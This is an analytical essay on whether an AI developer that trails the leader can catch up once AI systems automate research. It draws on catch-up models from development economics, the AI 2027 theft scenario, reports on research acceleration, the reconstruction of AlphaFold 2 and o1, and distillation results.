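# The advantage of backwardness in automated AI research

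## A follower whose AI systems do the research

The advantage of backwardness is the idea from development economics that a country or firm starting behind can grow faster than the leader, because it can adopt methods the leader had to discover. Whether this applies to artificial intelligence (AI) has become a practical question because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI.

The leader is the developer with the most advanced AI systems and research methods at a given time, and a follower is a developer behind the leader that is trying to close the gap. A follower that steals or otherwise obtains a copy of a model that can do AI research is no longer short of researchers. But it still lacks whatever the leader has discovered and kept secret, and its new researchers will have to rediscover much of that. The dispute is over whether such a follower gains ground or uses up its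 effort duplicating the leader's work.

### Computing power, techniques and weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly feed the network text or tasks, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the weights slightly. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

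A developer can get a better model by using more computing power, which means more chips or a longer training run, or by using better techniques. A better technique is any method that improves an AI system for the same computing power, such as a new network architecture, a training recipe, or a way of making training data. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit better techniques with about half of past progress and computing power with the other half. A follower has to buy or build its own chips, but a technique is information, so a follower that learns it can in principle use it too.

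Weights are also information, but they contain the result of the research without the instructions for repeating it. A finished model's weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow. The file does not contain the training code, the training data or the record of failed experiments, though an expert may be able to infer some of the methods from the weights. So a follower can have a copy of the leader's best model and still be unable to make the next one the way the leader would.

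### AI systems as researchers

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It groups the tasks by the two main jobs at the leading companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

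An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out tasks like these with little or no human help. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought Research, says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in the field. A company whose model matched them could run thousands of copies or more, if it had the chips. In a cycle called the research loop, the copies would help to build a better model, and copies of that model would do the research faster. People disagree about how much the loop will accelerate. At the workshop, Toner and colleagues found that people with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

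The loop was partly in place by the autumn of 2026. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published that September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff relied on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. As of mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

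OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish a research task with no human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35%, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone.

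In the same report, the median OpenAI researcher, asked hypothetically, was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. This suggests that access to such a model is already worth a large block of chips or people. But people who use a tool all day may overrate it, and a follower's staff might get less out of a copied model.

The clearest outside estimate of the effect on overall progress concerns Anthropic, another of the leading developers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning,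 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A follower may have to rediscover techniques that a leader guards in this way.

### A stolen model as a snapshot

*AI 2027* uses a fictional theft to put some concrete numbers on the problem. In April 2025, a group around the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published this scenario, a timeline of how AI development might go. Its leader is an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its follower is an invented Chinese one, DeepCent.

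In the story, by early 2026 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-1 that makes its algorithmic progress (the discovery of better techniques) 50% faster than it would be without AI help. A year earlier, a thief could have gained at most some secrets about methods. Now, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing Agent-1's weights. China's leaders hesitate because they may succeed only once and a better model is on the way. Their hesitation makes sense because a stolen copy would not improve along with the original. If it did, the best plan would be to steal it as early as possible.

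They wait until February 2027 and steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 further every day, so DeepCent's copy is out of date within a day. The copy gives DeepCent research labour of a fixed quality, in an amount that depends on its computing power, which is about half of OpenBrain's. In March, OpenBrain makes major breakthroughs with the help of thousands of copies of Agent-2. One lets the model think in a richer internal medium than written text, and another is a more efficient way for a model to learn from the results of its own high-effort work. DeepCent cannot learn how to do either from the stolen file. OpenBrain builds both into a new system, Agent-3, which raises the speed-up from three times to four.

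DeepCent can train its copy further, and the copy can help with the work, so its quality is not strictly fixed. In the story, DeepCent has a mix of lower-grade chips that are awkward to use together, a problem that takes mostly effort and testing to fix. It puts Agent-2 to work on this, and within a month or so it uses its hardware almost as well as the American companies use theirs. The theft therefore gives DeepCent its own research loop, but it starts that loop with the leader's February model, without the techniques that produced the model, and has to supply every later improvement itself.

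Kokotajlo and colleagues have since revised the scenario's timing, first later and then earlier. In a note added in November 2025, they said that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%, using data up to July 2026. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

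The largest revision came on November 10, 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimate for Anthropic into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. They all now think 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. I would not rely heavily on the five-month figure, because METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3.

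Lifland and colleagues still expect that if a company trains such an AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights as well. Stealing the recipe would differ from stealing Agent-2 because it would give the follower techniques, leaving it less to rediscover.

### Technique gap and time lag

There are two ways to measure how far behind a follower is, and they can disagree. The technique gap is the number of techniques that the leader has and the follower lacks. The time lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. With invented numbers:

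- The leader has 100 techniques and the follower has 70, so the technique gap is 30.
- The leader had 70 techniques twelve months ago, so the time lag is twelve months.

Now suppose both sides automate their research and each finds 60 techniques over the next year, twice the leader's old pace. The leader ends the year with 160 and the follower with 130. The technique gap is still 30, but the leader had 130 techniques only six months earlier, so the time lag has halved. One observer could truthfully describe this follower as catching up and another could describe it as standing still. (Techniques also differ in value, so it can make more sense to express the gap as efficiency: how much more computing power the follower needs to get the same result.)

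The same calculation works for the theft in *AI 2027*. Let one unit be the techniques that OpenBrain would find in a month without AI help. Suppose, generously, that DeepCent's staff are as good as OpenBrain's and that DeepCent gets the full threefold benefit from Agent-2 despite having fewer chips. Once Agent-3 is at work, OpenBrain finds four units a month and DeepCent finds three. The technique gap grows by one unit a month, more slowly than it would have without the theft.

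That calculation assumes that DeepCent needs as much effort to find a technique as OpenBrain did. If DeepCent can rediscover what OpenBrain already knows with less than three quarters of the original effort, the gap shrinks instead. The argument about backwardness in automated research is largely about how much effort rediscovery takes.

One argument that catching up will take little effort is that the follower knows a system as good as the leader's can exist. The leader had to search without knowing whether there was anything to find, and it spent resources on every dead end. The follower may have some idea of what the leader's system can do and what it cost. It can drop a line of work that looks hopeless and persist with one it has reason to think will work. It also still has the easier discoveries ahead of it, while the leader has used them up. On this view, an hour of automated research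 produces more progress for the follower than for the leader.

The opposing view is that the follower's researchers spend their effort rediscovering what the leader already knows. Even when the follower knows that a technique exists, it has to run experiments to find out what the technique is, with fewer chips and an older model. Each success only brings it to where the leader used to be. Meanwhile, the leader's researchers, who are better and still improving, put all their effort into techniques that nobody has yet. On this view, a stolen model could triple the follower's research speed, and the follower could still fall further behind every month.

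## How followers catch up in development economics

Economists have argued for more than a century about whether countries benefit from being behind a leader, and the same question arises for AI developers. They have developed equations for when a follower gains from its distance behind the leader, and they have documented many followers that gained nothing.

### Borrowed industry in Germany and Russia

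In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen tried to explain why Germany had industrialised so quickly after starting far behind Britain. He argued that Germany adopted machinery and methods the British had developed by trial and error over generations, without much of what had grown up around them. Veblen thought a technology was only loosely connected to the customs of the people who used it, so a community that borrowed it from another culture would not adopt those customs intact.

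Going first also put Britain at a disadvantage. The best-known example in the book is the railway. British freight wagons were small, and the tracks, sidings and terminals were built to fit them, so replacing the wagons meant replacing nearly everything else. A country that built its railways later could choose a better wagon size from the start.

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron turned this into a general theory of latecomers in a 1952 essay, later the title piece of his 1962 book *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*. Karl Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future, which Gerschenkron considered a half-truth. He argued that backward countries often industrialised at a different speed from the leader and organised their industry differently.

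Latecomers industrialised quickly largely by borrowing technology. The further behind a country was, the more existing methods it could adopt. Latecomers often went straight to the newest equipment even though their labour was cheap, because reliable factory workers were scarce. German blast furnaces soon surpassed British ones, and by the early twentieth century those of southern Russia were overtaking the German ones.

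Such equipment came in large, expensive units, and a latecomer needed a way to pay for it. British factories had started small and grown out of their owners' profits. German firms relied on big banks that supplied long-term capital and helped run them. In Russia, where capital was even scarcer and commercial trust too low for banks of that kind, the state raised the money through taxes and directed it into industry. Veblen had stressed what Germany could leave behind, but Gerschenkron's cases show that a latecomer, though spared the work of invention, had to devise new institutions before it could use the inventions.

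### Growth that rises with distance

Nelson and Phelps (1966) put the idea into equations in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They started from the observation that American farmers with more education tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. They thought these farmers were better at following technical information and at telling promising ideas from unpromising ones. A less educated farmer was prudent to wait until his neighbours had succeeded with a new technique.

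Nelson and Phelps's two models both separate the technology in use, A, from the best available knowledge, T, which grows at a constant rate. In the simpler model, the technology in use today matches the best knowledge from a fixed number of years ago, and education shortens that lag. Nelson and Phelps thought it unreasonable that the lag should be the same regardless of how profitable the unused techniques were.

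So they proposed a model in which the follower's growth depends on the size of the gap:

growth of A = c(T/A − 1)

Here c is the rate of absorption, which rises with education. If A is half of T, the bracket equals 1 and the follower grows at rate c. If A is a quarter of T, the bracket equals 3 and the follower grows at 3c. As the follower catches up, its growth slows until it matches the growth of T. The proportional gap then stops shrinking, so the follower never fully catches up while T keeps growing.

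The size of the remaining gap depends on how fast T grows. Suppose c is 0.5 a year. Growth rates here are continuous, so growth of 1.0 a year multiplies a level by about 2.7. If T grows at 0.5 a year, the follower settles at half of T and runs about 17 months behind. If T grows at 1.0 a year, the follower settles at a third of T but runs only about 13 months behind. A faster frontier therefore widens the gap in level and shortens the time lag, even though the follower is no better at absorbing.

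### Two forms of catch-up

In Nelson and Phelps's model the follower does no research of its own, and nobody in particular produces T. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that appeared in 2005, made T the level of a leading country and gave the follower some research. They then compared two versions of the absorption term, one open-ended and one capped:

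- Open-ended: growth of A = g + c(T/A − 1)
- Capped: growth of A = g + c(1 − A/T)

The follower's own research contributes growth of g. Benhabib and Spiegel call the open-ended form "confined exponential" and the capped form "logistic". The equations look alike and give nearly the same answer for a follower close behind the leader, but not for a distant one. As the distance increases, the growth added by absorption rises without limit in the open-ended form but never exceeds c in the capped form.

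As an example, let the leader grow at 1.0 a year, with g at 0.4 and c at 0.5. The follower then grows at these rates:

| Follower's level as a share of the leader's | Growth, open-ended form | Growth, capped form |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 25% | 1.90 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 4.90 | 0.85 |

In the open-ended form, the follower matches the leader's growth of 1.0 when it is at about 45% of the leader's level. It gains ground if it starts below that level and slips back if it starts above. In the capped form, the follower's growth is at most g plus c, or 0.9, so it never reaches 1.0. A follower that starts at half the leader's level is at 37% after one year, 15% after five and 7% after ten, and it keeps falling behind without limit.

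Raising c to 1.0 lifts the ceiling in the capped form to 1.4, and the follower settles at 40% of the leader's level. So in that form a follower needs a minimum level of skill to avoid falling further and further behind. In the open-ended form, any c above zero is enough, although a low c still leaves the follower far behind the leader.

Even a successful follower that settles at 45% of the leader's level remains about nine and a half months behind. In both forms of the model, it can draw level only if its own research, g, becomes as fast as the leader's. Absorption can speed up a follower that has fallen far behind, but it can't produce a new leader by itself.

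Which form applies depends on what copying costs when a follower is very far behind. Benhabib and Spiegel show this by adapting a model by Barro and Sala-i-Martin in which a poor South copies products from a rich North. If the cost of copying the next product falls towards zero as the South drops further back, catch-up takes the open-ended form, because there is always something nearly free to copy. If the cost falls only to some minimum, the South's resources limit how many products it can copy each year, and a leader that advances faster than that pulls further ahead.

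A minimum cost seems more plausible for a follower that has to rediscover techniques, since an experiment uses computing power however old the technique is. Distant technologies may be hard to adopt or may not suit the follower's conditions, which Benhabib and Spiegel give as another reason for a cap. For example, a method designed for a country with plenty of capital per worker may do little for one without it.

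Both forms also favour the follower, because Benhabib and Spiegel keep the algebra simple by counting all of a country's skilled labour towards both its own research and absorption. An AI developer's chips cannot be counted twice in this way, because a chip being used to recover an old technique is not available to test a new one.

The follower does worse in this example if it has to divide its researchers. In the open-ended form with c at 0.5, it grows fastest with everyone on absorption as long as it is below about 56% of the leader's level, and it settles at 33% of that level instead of 45%. In the capped form with c at 1.0, it grows slightly slower than the leader even with everyone on absorption, so its share of the leader's level gradually falls towards zero instead of settling at 40%.

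### The record of countries

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, Abramovitz (1986) tested the prediction that countries with lower productivity grow faster. He reasoned that followers gain more from replacing old equipment. When a leading country replaces a twenty-year-old machine with the best available one, it gains twenty years of technical progress. A follower's machine of the same age may have been outdated when it was installed, so replacing it brings a larger gain.

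He used Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour worked in 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The rank correlation between a country's starting level and its growth over the whole period was −0.97, so the order of growth was almost exactly the reverse of the starting order. The spread of productivity (the standard deviation divided by the mean) among the 15 countries other than the United States fell from 0.5 to 0.15.

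On average, the 15 countries made no net gain on the United States in more than a century, although these figures seem to strongly support an advantage of backwardness. The countries converged much more on each other than on the leader.

Abramovitz's explanation was that the most rewarding technologies of the period favoured large-scale production and used a lot of capital and natural resources, and the United States had plenty of both and an unusually large market. A follower could know exactly how an American factory worked and still benefit less from building one. Something similar could happen with AI techniques that are worthwhile only on a very large number of chips.

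Catch-up also came in bursts. From 1870 to 1890 the correlation was only −0.32. The Second World War widened the average gap behind the United States by 39% between 1938 and 1950, and the fastest catch-up on record followed. Abramovitz attributed the post-war surge to three things that had not previously occurred together: the gap was large, the followers now had educated workers and experience running large enterprises, and conditions such as open markets and stable money encouraged investment.

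Abramovitz called the second of these "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky. It covers technical competence, for which years of education are a rough proxy, along with political, commercial, industrial and financial institutions. He wrote that a country has strong potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced".

Nobody knows how to measure social capability, as he admitted, so anyone can explain a failure to catch up afterwards by saying that the country lacked it. He also pointed out a related problem with his sample. All 16 countries had become rich by the time he studied them, so the sample left out countries that had stayed poor.

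Benhabib and Spiegel's sample is less selective, covering 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, including many very poor ones. They measure total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Thailand and Zambia both started at about 20% of the American level, but by 1995 Thailand had reached 39% and Zambia had dropped to 9%. Productivity fell outright in ten of the countries.

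Economists call this pattern conditional convergence. A poor country tends to grow faster than a rich one if the two are alike in things such as schooling, investment and institutions, but being poor is not enough. In the equations, c differs from country to country, so of two followers at the same distance from the leader, one can catch up while the other falls further behind.

Benhabib and Spiegel also tested which form of catch-up fits the data better. They wrote one equation with an adjustable exponent, which becomes the open-ended form at −1 and the capped form at 1, and estimated the exponent. They measured skill by the average years of schooling of people over 25. Any exponent above zero means a country can fall behind permanently. Their main estimate was 2.3. It was not significantly different from 1, but it was significantly above zero only at the 10% level, which is weak support.

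From a version of the equation they preferred, Benhabib and Spiegel calculated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that line, 22 grew more slowly than the United States over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel found this striking because they counted 49 of the 84 countries as growing faster than the United States, but their table of growth rates shows only 32. On those figures, 29 of the 56 followers above the line also failed to gain on the United States, so clearing it gave a country only about an even chance of gaining.

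The line also came from the same data used to check it, and other versions of the equation put it anywhere from 1.29 to 2.75 years. The evidence therefore favours a cap on absorption but does not settle the matter. It is fairly clear that a large gap did not enable the least educated countries to catch up.

The minimum level of schooling rises when the leader innovates faster, which in the equation happens when its people have more schooling. Americans had more schooling by 1995, and the estimated minimum had risen to 1.95 years. Schooling in most follower countries had risen by much more than the minimum had, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

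### Research as a way of learning

Schooling is a crude measure of the ability to use other people's technology. For firms, research is a closer one. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that a firm's research and development produces innovations and also builds its ability to recognise, understand and exploit outside knowledge, which they called absorptive capacity. For example, a firm with no chemists gets little from a rival's chemistry paper, even if the paper is free.

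A follower that spends a year rediscovering a known method adds nothing to the world's knowledge, but it may find the next outside idea easier to understand. This partly justifies counting the same researchers towards both g and c. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is hard to absorb, as it would be for an AI follower that has only scattered hints about the leader's methods.

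Rachel Griffith, Stephen Redding and John Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, looked for both effects in industries across twelve developed countries. For each industry, they measured how far each country's productivity was behind the leading country's. They then tested whether research raised growth directly, and whether it raised growth more in industries that were further behind.

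They found that research raised productivity growth directly, and that lagging industries that did more of it closed the gap faster. Education also mattered, while trade had only a small effect. The industries were all in developed economies, so the result is better evidence about a follower that already has competent researchers than about one starting from nothing.

An automated researcher would be an unusual kind of absorptive capacity because a follower with a stolen model would have skilled labour at once, while countries took decades to raise their average schooling. That could raise both g and c and might put the follower above a threshold like the one in the capped form.

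### A disadvantage of backwardness

The Chinese-Australian economist Yang Xiaokai argued that easy imitation can harm countries that develop late. In a 2002 lecture in Beijing, he called this the "curse to the late comer", a phrase he took from an economist named Watson. A latecomer can imitate technology more easily than institutions, he said, because institutional reform threatens people who benefit from the existing arrangements. Imported technology lets the country grow quickly for a while without reform, which removes the pressure to reform. The problems it has put off then damage its long-run growth. Yang proposed that latecomers imitate the leading country's constitutional order before its technology.

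In a well-known debate with Yang, the economist Justin Yifu Lin emphasised the gains from borrowing technology, which costs a latecomer much less than inventing it. China's rapid growth after 2002 fits Lin's view but does not refute Yang's, because Yang accepted that imitation brings rapid growth at first. He expected the harm to come later but did not say when, which makes his claim hard to test.

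Veblen thought Germany gained by taking British machines without British customs, but Yang feared that some of what a borrower leaves behind is needed to keep developing new technology. Cohen and Levinthal similarly warned in 1990 that a firm that neglects a field early on may never be able to develop expertise in it. An AI developer that always waited for the leader's next method might save money each year but gradually lose the ability to find methods itself.

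### The conditions for an advantage

Backwardness speeds up a follower only if several things are true:

- The follower can observe the leader's methods, or at least enough of them to copy.
- It has the skill to understand and use what it observes.
- The methods work at the follower's scale and with its resources.
- Copying gets much cheaper with distance, or the leader moves slowly enough for the follower to keep up despite a minimum cost.
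- The effort that goes into copying does not take too much away from the follower's own research, now or later.

Observation matters most for AI because it is where an AI follower differs most from the followers economists have studied. German manufacturers could buy British machines and hire people who had worked with them. The farmers in Nelson and Phelps's example learned about new techniques from journals, seed companies and the Department of Agriculture, all of which wanted them to know. Nelson and Phelps therefore defined T as knowledge available to those who might use it. An AI leader that keeps its techniques secret has a level of technology well above what any follower can see.

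The open-ended form gives a rough idea of how far secrecy would set the follower back. In the example with c at 0.5, the follower settled at 45% of the leader's level. If the techniques it can see are enough to reach only half the leader's level, absorption moves it towards that lower target instead. It then settles at 23% of the leader's level, and its time lag grows from about nine and a half months to about 18. If it can see nothing, it grows only through its own research, at 0.4 a year against the leader's 1.0, and falls behind without limit. This last result assumes that g stays at 0.4 even while the follower still has easier discoveries ahead of it.

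## Copying, reconstruction from clues and blind rediscovery

The followers in the economists' models adopt methods that they can see. An AI follower sees some of the leader's methods in full, some in part and some not at all, and it needs a different amount of effort in each case:

- Copying: the follower uses a technique whose working details it has received, read or taken.
- Reconstruction from clues: the follower works a technique out from partial information, which may be only the fact that the technique exists.
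- Blind rediscovery: the follower finds a technique the leader already has, with no information from the leader.

Catch-up theory is mostly about copying. Blind rediscovery is ordinary research that happens to repeat earlier work, and the follower may never learn that someone else did it first.

### How knowledge reaches a follower

A follower may be copying one technique while it rediscovers another, depending on how word of each one gets out.

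| Channel | What the follower gets | Which case it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | The method, often without the exact settings or the failures | Copying if the paper is complete, otherwise reconstruction |
| Staff who change jobs | Working details, including what failed | Copying of the techniques they worked on |
| Leaked code and training recipes | Working details | Copying |
| A product that outsiders can query | The system's behaviour and answers | Reconstruction |
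| News that something works | Proof that a solution exists | Reconstruction, from the weakest of clues |
| Stolen weights | A working model and its structure | Copying of the model, reconstruction of most of the methods behind it |

Firms in other industries learn about their rivals in similar ways. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked executives in 130 lines of business to rate how well each way works on a scale from 1 to 7. Taking a rival's product apart scored 4.8 for learning about new products but only 4.1 for new production processes, which stay inside the rival's factory. An AI developer's training methods are similarly hidden, since customers see only the finished model.

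Hiring the rival's researchers and reading publications both scored about 4. The firm's independent research scored highest, at 5.0 for products and 4.8 for processes. One executive explained that research into what a competitor has done can also help a firm's other projects, much as Cohen and Levinthal argued.

### What stolen weights show

A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but learning the leader's methods from the weight file is harder. In the internet forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor points out that such a file at least lists the model's tensors (its blocks of numbers), with their sizes and often informative names. An engineer can infer much of the network's structure from this list. If a detail is missing, such as the simple function the network applies between layers, the engineer can try the standard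 options and keep the one that works best.

Another contributor guessed that rebuilding what was missing could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the architecture contained. That range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. For comparison, the contributor noted that getting Google's Gemma model to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. A thief who could reach the weights could probably also reach some of the code, and would learn most of the model's structure from it.

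The follower needs the training recipe as well as the structure. Two developers could build identical networks and end up with very different models because they chose different training data, ordered it differently or rewarded different behaviour. The file records none of those choices, so the follower has to reconstruct them, though it can compare its attempts with a finished model.

### The value of a clue

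Clues are valuable because most research effort goes into ideas that fail. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to test. A researcher who tests them one at a time needs 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. A clue that narrows the field to two cuts the average to 1.5 months, saving nearly three quarters of the time, even though it contains no working method.

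That example assumes the researcher already knows that one of the ten directions works, which the leader did not know. Suppose the leader thought there was an even chance that all ten would fail. Trying them in turn takes 5.5 months on average if one works and ten months if none does, so the leader would spend an average of 7.75 months on a problem, with a 50% chance of finding a technique. Over many such problems, it spends an average of 15.5 months per technique found. A follower that takes up only problems it knows someone has solved spends an average of 5.5 months per technique.

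The news that a solution exists also gives the follower a reason to persist. Say a researcher has ten equally promising directions, at most one of which works, and the first eight have failed. If she started with even odds that any of them would work, the ninth now has a one in twelve chance, compared with one in two if she knows that one of them does.

If a clue points to two directions that both fail, the researcher spends two months on them and then needs another 4.5 months on average to search the remaining eight. But a clue that is right seven times in ten still cuts the average search from 5.5 months to three.

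If the follower had enough chips, its automated researchers could test all ten directions at once. The search would then take a month with or without the clue, but with the clue it would use a fifth of the computing power. Either way, the clue does not shorten the work after the search. If turning the right direction into a working technique takes three more months, the clue reduces the total from 8.5 months to 4.5 for a follower testing one direction at a time.

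### What imitation costs in industry

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes the first attempt to measure the cost of imitation, a study he published with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Rivals had already legally imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated how much an imitation would cost and how long it would take. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long.

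The cost of imitation varied widely between products. For about half of them, it was either less than 40% or more than 90% of the cost of developing the original, and for about one in seven, it was at least as high as the original cost. Many of these last products came from firms with long experience in the field and know-how that no patent disclosed. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to publish a secret.

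Levin and colleagues found similar results when they surveyed executives. In 104 of 127 industries, the typical answer was that duplicating a major new process without a patent would cost 51% to 100% of what the innovator had spent on research. Duplication took one to three years in most industries. The executives usually thought that only three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation.

In the example based on *AI 2027*, the follower gains ground if rediscovery takes less than three quarters of the original effort. It would gain ground at Mansfield's average of 65%, but not at 90%. Mansfield's figures may be too high for AI, because they include factories and marketing, on which an imitator probably saves less than it does on research. They may also be too low, because an imitator could usually buy the product and examine it, which an AI follower cannot do with a technique the leader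 uses only internally.

### AlphaFold 2 and o1

In late 2020, DeepMind won by a wide margin at CASP14, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their sequences. At the conference, DeepMind described five features of its system, AlphaFold 2, but did not publish the method. One feature was that the network passed information back and forth between the protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts.

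A group centred on David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second in the contest, tried to match it. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) report trying many combinations of the five features. Their best network, RoseTTAFold, added a third track that worked on three-dimensional coordinates alongside the other two. It was running in a continuous blind test by mid-May 2021, and they published it in July, about seven months after the contest.

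RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with less computing power can compete, reports that RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Baek and colleagues thought their limited hardware might be one reason for the gap.

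DeepMind published its full method on the same day. A follower that had waited could have copied the better system, but would have missed what the group learned along the way, including how to predict the shapes of protein complexes directly from their sequences.

Followers caught up with OpenAI's o1 even faster. OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, as a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. But it kept the details and the model's full reasoning secret. Within months, several developers had reasoning models of their own, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, and o1 solved 79.2%.

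Researchers who had heard about o1 still had a lot to find out. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that two approaches did not work well for them, scoring every step of a solution and searching through branching lines of reasoning the way DeepMind's Go-playing systems searched through moves. They succeeded with a simple reward for a correct final answer in a readable format.

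Even that failed on the first models they tried, which had 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and worked only on larger ones. (A 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics did improve in a separate experiment.) A follower with the right idea could easily have tested it on a small model and given up. Others started from the same news but tried different methods. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) describes a team that first tried to reproduce o1 with tree search, and then by training a model on the outputs of o1-mini, a smaller model in the o1 series.

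It is hard to know how much the news of o1 helped DeepSeek. Months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, so it might have built a reasoning model anyway. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had probably done most of the work already. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the followers' real lag was longer than it looks when measured from the announcement.

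AlphaFold 2 and o1 probably make reconstruction look easier than it usually is. In both cases the leader announced its result and revealed part of the method, and capable teams were already working on the same problem. Outsiders may not know about any of a leader's techniques that nobody else has reconstructed. These cases also don't show how the same teams would have done without the clues. Researchers can make that comparison more directly by giving hints to some AI agents and not to others.

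### Distillation

A follower can sometimes get the benefit of a technique without learning it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and collects the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it. After discarding wrong answers if it chooses, the developer trains the student to produce similar text. Distillation originally meant training the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output, which outsiders usually cannot see.

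Guo and colleagues distilled R1 into smaller models that other companies had released. They trained these student models on 800,000 examples generated with R1 and used no reinforcement learning. The table gives the results for students based on Alibaba's Qwen models. MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
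|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, with 37 billion active at a time | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 36% of its score on AIME. A follower that judged its distilled model only by MATH-500, the easier test, would underestimate how far the model fell short of the original.

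Guo and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-weight model without a teacher, using large-scale reinforcement learning, the method that had produced R1. It solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from R1's answers.

Distillation also takes little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion. The comparison overstates the savings, because the student models had already been trained with a lot of computing power. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can give a developer broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it.

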